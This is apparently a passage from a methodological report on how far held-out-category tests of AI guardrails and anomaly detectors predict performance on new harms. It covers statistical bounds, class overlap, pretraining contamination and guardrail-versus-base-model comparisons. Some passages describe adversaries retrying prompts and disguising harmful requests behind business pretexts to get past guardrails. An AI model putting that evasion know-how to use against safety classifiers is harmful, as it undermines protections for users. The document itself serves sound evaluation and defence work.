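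Even the lowest score on a withheld category is likely to be too optimistic, because the worst of a few categories is rarely the worst of all possible ones. If one category in ten is a serious blind spot, four categories drawn at random would have a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of including no blind spot, and 14 would have a 23% chance. LEG caught 43 of the 44 prompts about false information, but adversaries can retry. If each prompt independently had the same 1-in-44 chance of getting through, someone who tried 30 different prompts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

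The main reply is that most adversaries have a specific goal. A person who wants help with fraud gains nothing from a guardrail's weakness on copyright. The minimum recall across subjects is the right figure only for someone who would be satisfied with any failure, such as a person trying to embarrass the developer. Everyone else faces the recall for their own subject, after searching for the best way to phrase the request. The minimum matters more when the categories are techniques, because several techniques may serve the same goal. For example, the random forest that Sarhan and colleagues tested missed most Fuzzers attacks on one version of the data, and an intruder looking for a flaw in a server may be able to use that method.

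Adversaries also don't see the scores, so they have to find the weak spot by trial and error, and failed attempts may get them blocked. Their success rate will often fall between the rates implied by the average and minimum scores. Leave-one-category-out at least supplies both figures, provided the developer publishes every score.

A withheld category does not test a detector against someone who adapts to it. Fomin makes this point about withheld datasets, which measure how a detector copes with a fixed change in its inputs, not how it holds up against an attacker who responds to it. Röchner and colleagues propose a separate benchmark for adversarial anomalies, since fraudsters and intruders deliberately make their activity look normal. A withheld category contains only attempts made before the detector existed, so none of them show what its opponents would learn from being blocked.

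## The view that failing the test means more than passing it

Supporters of a third view, between the other two, accept that a withheld category is a poor copy of an unknown threat, but think that failing the test can still be informative. If a guardrail trained without fraud examples misses most fraud prompts, its developer has found a harm that the training doesn't extend to. A developer whose guardrail catches them knows that it generalises to fraud, but has learned only a little about other harms.

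### Why a failure might count for more

"This detector catches every new kind of threat" is a universal claim, so one counterexample refutes it, but no number of successes can prove it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) applies this reasoning, from the philosopher Karl Popper, to AI safety in general. On this account, a safety claim is a conjecture that has to survive severe tests, and researchers learn more from the 0.1% of cases a system gets wrong than from the 99.9% it gets right.

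How far a test result should change developers' estimate of performance on the next threat depends partly on how hard the test is. Failing an easy test is more informative than passing it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) gives an example from tests for dangerous capabilities, which it credits to Righetti. A model that can't answer questions about biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that can isn't necessarily dangerous, since answering them is much easier than helping a novice build a bioweapon. If the critics are right that withheld categories are easier than future threats, failing on a withheld category is also more informative than passing. A detector that misses fraud when the prompts have a familiar style and nobody is trying to evade it will probably do no better without those advantages. If the withheld category is harder than future threats, however, passing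 is more informative than failing.

It also depends on how common failures are. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the evidence from a clean record with the evidence from a single failure. Suppose the failure rate is either p or half of p, and a developer runs n independent trials. A clean record favours the lower rate by a factor of

[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]ⁿ

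and exactly one failure favours the higher rate by a factor of

2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ⁻¹

With 520 prompts and p at 0.1%, a clean record favours the lower rate by a factor of 1.3 and a single failure favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.5, so the failure is stronger evidence. With p at 1%, a clean record favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. A single failure also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because the higher rate would normally have produced around five failures.

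Kaur's formulas are written for prompts, but they work equally well if each trial is a withheld category. If there are 12 categories and the detector's failure rate is either 2% or 1%, one failure shifts the odds toward 2% by a factor of 1.8, while a clean record shifts them toward 1% by a factor of only 1.1. If the rate is instead either 20% or 10%, a clean record shifts the odds toward 10% by a factor of 4.1, and even one failure is mild evidence for the lower rate. When one rate is double the other, the two results carry equal weight if the higher rate is about 5.8%. So failing the test means more than passing it only if the detector would catch nearly every new category.

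### What a pass supports

Suppose a developer sets a pass mark, such as 80% recall, and a detector passes on 12 of 12 withheld categories. Let q be the chance that it fails on the next one. If the categories are independent draws from a single pool, the chance of 12 passes is (1 − q)¹². The 95% upper bound on q is the value that makes this equal to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

A perfect score on 12 categories is compatible with failing on about one new category in five. If the true failure rate were any higher, a perfect score would occur less than one time in 20.

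The most likely failure rate is below the upper bound. Someone who started by treating every failure rate as equally plausible would put the chance of failing on the next category at 1 in 14, or about 7%. But ruling out a high failure rate requires many more categories than most tests include. *SafeWatch* (2024), for example, tested a video guardrail on four new categories. The last column below compares each number of categories with tests and taxonomies of that size, regardless of their results.

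| Categories withheld, all passed | 95% upper bound on q | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | *SafeWatch*; Islam and Surdeanu |
| 6 | 39% | Zaro |
| 8 | 31% | *SafeVision* |
| 9 | 28% | Sarhan and colleagues |
| 12 | 22% | The example above |
| 14 | 19% | Every WildGuardMix category, including "other harms" |
| 28 | 10% | Every narrow category in the ProGuard taxonomy |
| 59 | 5% | Twice the ProGuard taxonomy |
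| 299 | 1% | More than ten times the ProGuard taxonomy |

A similar result holds for exchangeable categories even if they are not independent. If 12 known categories and one new one are exchangeable, each is equally likely to score lowest, so the new one has a 1-in-13 chance of doing so. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) extends this to several new groups. The chance that at least one of N new groups does worse than all K tested ones is N/(N + K). The paper's data had 183 groups of images for setting a threshold and 416 for evaluation, which gives 69%. For a guardrail tested on 12 categories, the next 12 to appear would have a 50% chance of including a new worst case.

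A failure also leaves the failure rate very uncertain. LEG clearly failed on one of four withheld categories, copyright, which gives an exact 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 81% for the failure rate. The lower limit is the rate at which one or more failures in four would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which one or fewer would. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) gives a formula for the upper limit. The copyright result establishes that LEG has a blind spot, but such blind spots could be anywhere from very rare to present in most categories. The count also depends on the pass mark. LEG caught exactly 80% of withheld fraud prompts, so a mark of 85% would turn one failure into two.

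These bounds cover only threats from the same pool. Kaur's argument is that a system might fail only on a kind of input that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all the inputs after release. Such a system can pass a test of any size and still fail almost every time in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that testing before release can't anticipate every future failure. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, the UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe.

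### Why more examples per category do not help

Extra fraud prompts add little to a forecast about other categories. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which all the questions in a group get the same result and the whole group counts as one observation.

Most real cases are less extreme, and a standard correction covers them. Let ρ be the correlation between the results for two prompts from the same category. It is 0 if the category makes no difference, and 1 if a detector catches either all of a category's prompts or none. For K categories with m prompts each, the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative about average recall is

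K × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

As m grows, this approaches K/ρ. LEG's scores on its four withheld categories imply a ρ of about 0.31. Its 175 test prompts were therefore equivalent to about 12 independent ones, and a million more from the same four categories would raise that only to about 13. An estimate of ρ from four categories is rough, but there is other evidence that guardrail performance varies a lot by category. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), a set of guardrails tested on content covered by Instagram's rules averaged an F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

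Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) reached a similar limit in a different way in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*. They wanted a range that would contain an observation from a new group, such as a new patient in a medical study, with a guaranteed probability of 1 − α. Their simplest method draws one observation from each known group, sorts them, and takes the range between a low and a high value. It needs at least 2/α − 1 groups, which is 39 for a 95% guarantee. With fewer groups, the only range it can guarantee is the full range of possible values, even if each group has thousands of observations.

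Adjusting the error bars for groups doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several ways of calculating error bars on simulated grouped questions. Only a Bayesian method that explicitly modelled the groups was reliable at every sample size.

### Related categories weaken the bounds

A developer could reach 59 categories by dividing fraud into types such as investment fraud, romance fraud and invoice fraud. But a detector that catches one of these will probably catch the rest, so the extra passes add little evidence. If 12 categories form four families of three that always pass or fail together, then 12 passes are equivalent to four, and the upper bound on q rises from 22% to 53%. With a correlation of 0.5 within each family, 12 categories count as roughly six, for a bound of about 39%. Kaur warns that putting a corrected sample size into the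 usual formula is only an approximation, but positive correlation always makes passing every category more likely at a given failure rate.

Real tests have this problem. The eight new categories in *SafeVision* include both alcohol and cocaine, and both guns and blood, so they probably provide fewer than eight independent results. A separate problem is that related categories in the training data make the withheld category easier, as with the denial-of-service attacks in Zaro's experiment. Withholding whole families of related categories fixes both problems but leaves even fewer units to count.

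The bounds can also fail when the next category comes from a slightly different pool. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested rules that should miss a target level of performance in no more than 5% of trials if the items are exchangeable. When the new items came from another part of the same dataset, one of the more cautious rules missed a 99% target in 30% of trials for one model. That shift was much smaller than the difference between fraud and a harm nobody has thought of.

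### "Testing the Test"

The asymmetry is useful only if failures are trustworthy, and *Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, June 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they are. The study examined the anomaly-detection version of a held-out category split. It used image datasets with ten classes, treating each class in turn as the anomaly and the other nine as normal. The detectors learned only from unlabelled normal images.

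They measured performance with AUROC, another name for the AUC described earlier. It is the share of anomaly-and-normal pairs in which the anomaly gets the higher score. If two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.3, and two normal items score 0.5 and 0.1, the anomaly scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A result below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank anomalies as more normal than the normal data, which Ascárate and colleagues call inversion.

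They suspected that inversion happens when the withheld class overlaps the normal ones, and they proposed a way to measure the overlap without training anything. For each image, the method calculates the share of its k nearest neighbours in the dataset that belong to a different class. The average of these shares over all images is the neighbourhood leakage. For example, if k = 5 and the nearest neighbours of a cat photograph are one other cat, two dogs, a deer and a frog, its leakage is 4/5, or 0.8. If a ship's neighbours are three ships and two aeroplanes, its leakage is 0.4, and the average for the two images is 0.6. In a dataset of ten equal classes mixed completely at random, leakage would be about 0.9.

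The experiments used Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and Imagenette (photographs of ten kinds of object). Each image was represented by either its raw pixels or a compressed code from a neural network trained only on the normal images. The three standard detectors were distance to the nearest neighbours, an isolation forest, and local outlier factor, which flags points in unusually sparse regions. Each row below covers 30 runs, one for each combination of withheld class and detector.

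| Dataset and representation | Leakage | AUROC below 0.5 | AUROC within 0.05 of 0.5 | Direction instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, pixels | 0.24 | 3% | 7% | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, code | 0.23 | 23% | 23% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 0.76 | 43% | 13% | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, code | 0.79 | 50% | 3% | 0.50 |
| Imagenette, pixels | 0.78 | 43% | 43% | 0.63 |
| Imagenette, code | 0.84 | 50% | 33% | 0.63 |

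Direction instability is 1 minus the share of withheld classes whose AUROC falls on the more common side of 0.5, with near-chance results counting for neither side. It is zero if the same direction of scoring works for every class. On CIFAR-10 pixels, 13 of 30 runs were inverted, compared with one of 30 on Fashion-MNIST pixels. AUROC scores were slightly more spread out on Fashion-MNIST, but nearly all were above chance.

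Reversing the scores would fix an inverted run, but only if the user already knew which class was the anomaly. When some classes need high scores and others need low ones, a user facing an unknown anomaly can't tell which direction to trust. Ascárate and colleagues also argue that a better detector would not necessarily solve the problem. It could score above 0.5 on every split by exploiting quirks of the dataset, without learning any general notion of what is unusual.

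They conclude that high-leakage splits are "geometry-dependent stress tests". The score on such a split measures how well a detector performs on a particular arrangement of classes, not how well it finds anomalies in general. They don't reject the method entirely, but recommend reporting leakage and direction instability alongside the AUROC.

The view that failure means more than success needs qualifying, because both results depend on how different the withheld class is from the normal data. A detector that fails on CIFAR-10 has a real weakness, since it would miss anomalies that closely resemble the normal images. But it might still catch most of the anomalies it meets in use, if those differ more from the normal data. In that case, the withheld class was harder to detect than the real threat, and failing the test is less informative than passing it. A good score on Fashion-MNIST may also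 reflect how different trousers are from bags more than how good the detector is.

The six rows provide only limited evidence that leakage predicts inversion. Their leakage values fall into two clusters, so the main comparison is between one dataset and two others. Within Fashion-MNIST, inversion rose from 3% to 23% while leakage barely changed.

The study also covers only images and three simple detectors, and its representations had never learned to tell the classes apart. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) used image networks that had learned the CIFAR-10 classes from labels. With a class removed from the detector's sample of normal data, the better of two simple detectors had an AUROC of at least 0.99 for all five classes tested. Overlap therefore depends heavily on the representation, although these networks had trained on the "anomalous" classes, an advantage they wouldn't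 have with a new class.

Ascárate and colleagues did not test guardrails, which learn from labelled harms instead of looking for distance from normal data. For a guardrail, the overlap most likely to matter is between the withheld harm and safe prompts. LEG's copyright result may be an example, given the harmless lookalikes discussed earlier. A developer could check for this overlap by finding the training examples nearest to each withheld prompt and counting how many are safe.

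### Other ways a failure can mislead

Some categories are hard even when a detector has trained on them. LEG missed 7 copyright prompts even after full training, and withholding copyright added only 10 more. Its F1 for highlighting the offending words was already low, and fell only from 47.7 to 40.4. Islam and Surdeanu report results for both versions. Without the fully trained score, a developer could mistake a hard category for a failure to generalise. Chance in training can have a similar effect, as it did with the port scans in Zaro's experiment.

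The result may also depend on which class the researcher calls the anomaly. Zhao and Akoglu (2020), in *On Using Classification Datasets to Evaluate Graph Outlier Detection*, used datasets of graphs (networks of connected points, such as molecules) with two classes each. They treated one class as normal and a small sample of the other as outliers, then swapped them. A detector that did well in one arrangement often did worse than chance in the other, and the two AUROCs added up to roughly 1. One class was usually more tightly clustered, and the classes overlapped. Most detectors are designed for dense normal data and scattered outliers, so they failed when the outliers came from the denser class.

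Newer detectors still show this sensitivity. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) swapped the classes on three graph datasets and reran 12 detectors. One detector's score rose from 64.5 to 76.5, while five others fell to between 44.9 and 51.4. The researchers kept settings tuned for the original arrangement, which may explain some of the change.

A failure can even come from a mistake in building the test. Balachandran audited a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the anomaly, and found an AUROC of 0.326. The memos were still in the detector's training data for normal documents, so it correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

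The leakage index from *Testing the Test* would not have caught this mistake. Balachandran tried it on 52 test set-ups, 20 of which had the same error added deliberately, and it separated good from bad no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52. The misplaced classes formed neat clusters, so they had few neighbours from other classes. A different check flags a test if a classifier given the labels can separate the "anomalous" class almost perfectly while unsupervised detectors do poorly. It identified 18 of the 20 faulty set-ups and wrongly flagged one of the 32 sound ones.

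Here, exposure to the withheld class made a working detector look broken, because the detector had learned to treat that class as normal. If a guardrail's training data already included a withheld harm labelled "unsafe", the exposure has the opposite effect and makes the guardrail look better at generalising than it is.

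## Was the withheld category really unseen?

Deleting a category from a dataset does not ensure that it is new to the model, which may have been trained on other data first. Most guardrails start from a language model trained on a vast amount of public text, and most image classifiers start from a network that somebody else trained on labelled photographs. If the withheld category appeared in that earlier data, a good score may reflect prior exposure and be a poor guide to how the system would handle a new category. Network intrusion detectors trained from scratch mostly avoid this problem, but guardrails rarely do. Computer-vision researchers encountered it first, and their work gives the best indication of how large the effect can be.

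### Zero-shot image recognition

In zero-shot image recognition, a system has to name objects from classes for which it had no training images. Instead, it gets a description of each class, usually a list of attributes such as stripes or hooves. It learns from other classes to link image features to attributes, and at test time it picks the unseen class whose attributes best fit the image. The image features come from a separate neural network, which in most studies had already trained on 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

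*Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Schiele and Akata, 2017) compared those 1,000 classes with the "unseen" test classes of four standard datasets. Six of the 10 test classes in AWA1, a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, were in ImageNet: chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus. Seven of the 12 test classes in aPY, a smaller dataset of animals and everyday objects, were also in ImageNet. The overlap was much smaller in SUN, a dataset of scenes (six of 72), and in CUB, a dataset of birds (one of 50). Every method tested was more accurate on the overlapping classes than on the others. Xian and colleagues argued that training the feature network is part of training the system, so the overlapping classes did not count as unseen.

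They corrected the splits by choosing new test classes, the same number as before, with none among the 1,000. An extended version of the study, *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017), gives results for 13 methods on both the standard and corrected splits. The table shows the accuracy of six of these methods, in per cent.

| Method | AWA1, standard | AWA1, corrected | aPY, standard | aPY, corrected |
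|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 80.6 | 53.0 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| GFZSL | 80.5 | 68.3 | 51.3 | 38.4 |
| ALE | 78.6 | 59.9 | 30.9 | 39.7 |
| SJE | 76.7 | 65.6 | 32.0 | 32.9 |
| SYNC | 72.2 | 54.0 | 39.7 | 23.9 |
| SSE | 68.8 | 60.1 | 31.1 | 34.0 |

On AWA1, all 13 methods lost between 9 and 28 points of accuracy, and their average fell from 69.8% to 53.3%. Xian and colleagues also collected new photographs of the same 50 kinds of animal and found similar drops. On SUN and CUB, where few classes overlapped, most scores changed by only a few points.

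The aPY results don't fit this pattern. More than half of its test classes had been in ImageNet, yet nine of the 13 methods did better on the corrected split, and the average rose slightly, from 31.4% to 32.0%. This is probably because the correction also replaces the test classes, and the new ones may be easier or harder to recognise. The correction replaced AWA1's test classes too, so its 16-point average drop doesn't isolate the effect of exposure. One comparison on SUN keeps the test classes the same. SYNC scored 62.8% with features from a network trained on MIT Places, a collection of scene photographs that includes some of the test classes, and 59.1% with features from one trained on ImageNet. Even here, part of the gap may arise because training on scene photographs helps with recognising scenes in general.

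Exposure also changed which method looked best, which weakens the argument that a held-out test can rank systems even when its scores are too high. On AWA1, SAE ranked first in accuracy among the 13 methods on the standard split and ninth on the corrected one.

Later researchers adopted the corrected splits. In *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017), Mishra, Reddy and colleagues reported 85.81% on the standard AWA1 split and 71.4% on the corrected one. They called the higher figure inconclusive under a strict definition of zero-shot learning.

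The usual zero-shot test also reveals that every image belongs to an unseen class, because the system chooses only among those classes. When Xian and colleagues added the training classes to the possible answers, ALE's accuracy on the corrected AWA1 test classes fell from 59.9% to 16.8%. For a guardrail that answers only "safe" or "unsafe", the possible answers don't reveal whether an input belongs to a new category.

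### The correction for video, with a control

Four years later the same problem turned up in video. Researchers who study zero-shot action recognition usually start from a network trained on Kinetics-400, a dataset of video clips showing 400 kinds of human action. Gowda, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues (2021) found in *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* that Kinetics covered 70 of the 101 classes in the popular test dataset UCF101 and 29 of the 51 in another, HMDB51. It covered 13 of the 16 classes in a third, which left too few unseen classes to build a test from.

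Comparing class names alone would have missed some of the overlap. For example, the clips for "typing" in UCF101 and "using computer" in Kinetics show much the same thing. Gowda and colleagues therefore ran a Kinetics-trained network on the test videos to see which Kinetics labels it predicted, and also measured how similar the class names were in meaning. They treated a class as seen if Kinetics had a broader version of it, so they excluded "cricket shot" and "cricket bowling" because Kinetics has "playing cricket". They kept "pizza tossing" in the test set because nobody tosses the dough in the Kinetics clips of "making pizza".

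"A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition" introduces the TruZe split, which puts all the classes that overlap with the pretraining data in the training set. On HMDB51, the accuracy of a method called OD fell from an average of 30.6% over ten random splits with the same number of test classes to 21.7% on TruZe. The accuracy of another method, Latem, fell from 17.8% to 9.4%.

Changing the classes could have made the test harder for other reasons, as with the image datasets, but Gowda and colleagues controlled for this by repeating the comparison with an older kind of video feature, computed by a fixed formula without pretraining. With those features the two kinds of split gave almost the same accuracy, so the TruZe classes were not much harder in themselves. The E2E method provides a second check. Its developers had removed the overlapping classes from Kinetics before pretraining,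 and its accuracy fell by only 1.7 points on HMDB51 and 1.1 on UCF101. Another method, CLASTER, lost only 3.4 and 1.9 points without that precaution, so the drop from removing exposure varies a good deal between methods.

### Exposure in language models

A researcher can check the class list of ImageNet or Kinetics for matches, but a language model's pretraining data have no such list. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) introduced FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model that Google researchers trained to follow instructions. They grouped language datasets into clusters by type of task and withheld each cluster in turn while training on the others. FLAN did better than the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given worked examples. Accuracy on withheld tasks also rose with the number of training clusters, as a defender of held-out categories would hope.

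The design keeps tasks from the withheld cluster out of FLAN's instruction training, but the pretraining text may still have contained such tasks. For example, the tasks in one withheld cluster involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, and a large collection of web pages may well include exercises of that kind.

In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) looked for such exposure by testing GPT-3 models and several open models on datasets released before and after each model's training data was collected, controlling for dataset difficulty. The models did surprisingly well on the older datasets. Li and Flanigan found further evidence by searching the available training data, getting models to reproduce task examples, and testing statistically whether particular items had been in training. On classification tasks that could not have been in the training data, the models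 rarely did significantly better than always guessing the most common answer. That last finding applies to the models of 2023, and much stronger ones have appeared since, but comparing dates remains a good way to detect exposure when nobody can inspect the training data.

Another approach changes the test material so that it can't have appeared in pretraining. Tests of compositional generalisation ask whether a model can use a familiar word in a grammatical role it never had in training. Pretraining undermines this control, because the corpus probably contains the word in every role. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky showed in 2022 that replacing the key words with ones absent from pretraining lowered the scores of pretrained models. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) describes an extended version of the experiment with the same result, in which accuracy dropped drastically for pretrained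 models and not at all for models trained from scratch. Some of the drop may come from the difficulty of handling strange words, but the results from models trained from scratch show that the new tests were not harder in general.

A guardrail developer could use this second design. Nobody knows how much of LEG's success on withheld fraud prompts comes from training on the other harm categories and how much from the pretraining of its underlying model, DeBERTa-v3. Training the same network from random starting weights, with and without fraud prompts in the training data, would help separate the two. If the network trained without fraud prompts did well on the categories it had seen but poorly on fraud, LEG's ability to generalise probably came from pretraining.

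### General-purpose models against guardrails

Larger guardrails allow a more direct check, because a general-purpose model can judge prompts against a written policy before anyone trains it as a guardrail. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, paired five guardrails with general-purpose models from the same families and gave all of them the policy text. The policy for the Aegis 2.0 test set covered familiar harms such as violence and harassment. The policy for FinancialRisk, a set of 2,333 prompts, covered risks specific to financial firms, such as biased investment advice and disclosure of confidential information. The scores below are F1 scores, from 0 to 1.

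| Guardrail and its general-purpose counterpart | Familiar policy: guardrail | Familiar policy: general model | Financial policy: guardrail | Financial policy: general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-9B, Gemma-2-9B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| ShieldGemma-2B, Gemma-2-2B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Granite-Guardian-8B, Granite-8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
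| Llama-Guard-3-1B, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The general model did better than the guardrail on the financial policy in four of the five pairs. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models had almost the same precision there (0.80 for the guardrail and 0.79 for the general model), but the guardrail caught 55% of violations and the general model caught 83%. So the general models could apply an unfamiliar policy without specialised guardrail training. That ability must have come from pretraining or from general instruction training, which often includes some safety examples. The financial dataset is newer than Llama 3.1, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the prompts, but it had certainly trained on plenty of text about finance.

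Liu and colleagues also trained guardrails themselves, so the same model can be compared before and after specialised training. After ordinary training on Aegis 2.0, Gemma-2-2B improved from 0.82 to 0.87 on the familiar policy but fell from 0.81 to 0.75 on the financial one. Its F1 for naming which financial rule a prompt had broken fell from 0.19 to 0.01. They attribute this to overfitting, and try to prevent it by deleting some of the policy's categories during training and rewriting the rules of others. With this change, Gemma scored 0.80 on the financial policy, close to its original score, and the smallest Llama model rose from 0.54 to 0.83. However, the validation data they used to develop the method included 800 other prompts from FinancialRisk, so the financial policy was not entirely new to it.

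These results affect how to interpret a held-out category score. Suppose a guardrail trained without fraud examples catches 80% of fraud prompts. If the general model it started from also catches 80%, the test provides no evidence that training on the other categories helped. If the general model catches 90%, the training has made the product worse at fraud. A developer who reports only the guardrail's score can't tell either case from one in which training on other harms helped.

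The comparison has to include false alarms. The general Llama model with 1 billion parameters had the highest recall of the ten models on the financial policy, 0.98, but its precision was 0.38, so 62% of its alarms were false. False-alarm counts for other models in the study imply that about 36% of the prompts were unsafe. If so, the model flagged about nine in ten of the safe prompts, and its F1 of 0.54 is about what it would have scored by flagging everything. The same model also had the highest recall on two other test sets that contained only unsafe prompts, 0.99 and 0.95. A test like the LEG experiment, which appears to have scored only unsafe prompts, would have ranked this nearly useless detector first.

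Some parts of the financial policy were also less new than others. On average, seven models missed 57% of violations of the rule on impartial financial advice and 54% of disclosures of confidential information. They missed only 17% of violations involving personal data, a category that the familiar policy already covered. Liu and colleagues conclude that guardrails struggle most with the categories that differ most from those in their training. This probably explains part of the gap, but the general 8-billion-parameter Llama model also did worst on the same unfamiliar categories, so some of them may be harder to judge. Averaging over an "unseen" policy that includes familiar harms makes performance on the unfamiliar ones look better than it is.

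### What stayed in ProGuard's training data

Yu and colleagues intended ProGuard to detect unknown risks, but its training included content from the categories that the test removes from the policy text. Training also rewarded the model for noticing when the right category was missing from the list and for suggesting a suitable name for it.

The test data were close to the training data in other ways. Three of the seven test sets came from Yu and colleagues' own dataset, and three others (Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails-V and LlavaGuard) came from collections that had also supplied training examples. Only the OpenAI Moderation set came from a source that they do not list among their training data. Yu and colleagues removed near-duplicates, so the test items were probably new. They call the test "truly" out of distribution because the synonyms used to score the model's suggested names had never appeared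 in training, but this makes only the wording new, not the harms.

Shared sources did not obviously inflate the scores for noticing that a category was missing. The larger ProGuard model had its best F1, 68, on the OpenAI set, but the smaller one had its worst there, 39. The effect of exposure is much clearer in the second half of the task, naming the missing category. Yu and colleagues scored each name from 0 to 100 by its similarity to the true name and its synonyms. On their own taxonomy, whose names the training had rewarded, the larger ProGuard model averaged 26 and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 7. ProGuard's advantage disappeared on the four outside taxonomies, where both models averaged about 18.

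Yu and colleagues fairly describe their set-up as an approximation of unknown risks in a controlled setting. To test the stronger claim, they would have to remove some categories from the training examples as well as from the policy, then check whether the model still identified those harms as outside the policy's remaining categories.

### Public prompts and new ones

A guardrail's training data may also include the test prompts themselves, because benchmarks are public and developers collect training data from the same places. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but it classified only 33.8% of the new prompts correctly, compared with 91.0% of the public ones. Young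 suggests that its training data may have included the public prompts, and recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise.

But the two groups of prompts differ in their share of harmless prompts as well as in age. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guardrail that lets nearly everything through would score much better on the public group even if it had never seen a prompt from either. Young's overall figures allow an estimate of recall on the harmful prompts alone. The last column is a range because Young does not say how many of the 10 harmless new prompts each model got right.

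| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | about 33% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B missed most harmful prompts in both the public and the new groups, and its recall hardly changed between them. Its apparent 26-point drop on new prompts came from the shortage of harmless prompts in that group. Young's conclusion that all the models got substantially worse on new attacks is therefore too strong. The mix of prompts explains very little of the drop for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, however. Both caught more than 80% of the harmful public prompts and fewer than half of the harmful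 new ones.

Prior exposure could explain those two large drops, but so could a difference in the type of attack. Many of the public prompts are well-known jailbreaks or open requests for something harmful. Young's new prompts mostly hide the request behind a business or research purpose, as when someone claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get into the company's database. Such prompts are difficult even for a model that has never seen a benchmark, because the same words could come from a real supplier. Young also wrote them in styles expected to succeed, and acknowledges that this could bias the result. There are only 145 new prompts, so the margin of error is about 8 points.

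Young accepts that the study can't prove contamination, and that a change in the type of prompt or overfitting to a style could produce the same gap. Testing new prompts written in the blunt style of the public benchmarks would help to tell these explanations apart. If Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of them, the problem would be disguised requests, but if it caught far fewer, memorised prompts would be the better explanation. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point across seven versions of the instructions around each prompt, and Young took this as a sign that the model had learned a general concept of harm. But the prompts themselves stayed the same, so a model that had memorised them would have been just as steady.

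### Whether pretraining is a fair advantage

Defenders of held-out categories can answer that seeing the withheld category in pretraining doesn't make the forecast wrong, because the shipped guardrail will have the same pretraining as the tested one. If general knowledge about fraud helps the guardrail catch fraud prompts that its safety training left out, general knowledge may also help with the next threat, and a test that removed it would underestimate the product. On this view, whether the guardrail works matters more than where its ability comes from.

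The argument is sound for a future threat that the pretraining data also describe. Let a be the share of future threats for which this is true, R_d the guardrail's average recall on them, and R_u its average recall on the rest. Expected recall on the next threat is then

a × R_d + (1 − a) × R_u

A test that withholds known categories measures something close to R_d, because people have already written about every harm that has a place in a taxonomy. It therefore overestimates recall by

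(1 − a) × (R_d − R_u)

For example, suppose a guardrail catches 80% of the threats its pretraining data covered and 50% of the rest, and future threats are split evenly between the two. Testing on a withheld category that the pretraining data covered would give an estimate of 80% recall, but actual recall on future threats would be 65%. There would be no error if the pretraining data covered every future threat, or if coverage had no effect on recall.

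The share a could be fairly high, because people may write about a threat before any taxonomy includes it. Victims of a new scam may discuss it online for months before a safety team gives it a category, and a model trained on those discussions could recognise the scam on the day the guardrail ships. Many other threats will be variations on old ones, so text about the old versions helps. But pretraining offers no direct knowledge of a drug that chemists invent after the data were collected, or of a code that a user makes up for one conversation. The model would have to infer the danger from what it knows about similar drugs or codes.

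Description alone may not be enough either, because a language model might have trained on a lot of text that treats a practice as normal, written by people who saw nothing wrong with it. By contrast, the feature networks in the image and video benchmarks had trained on labelled examples of the test classes. The size of the drop on AWA1 or HMDB51 is therefore a poor guide to the difference between R_d and R_u for a guardrail.

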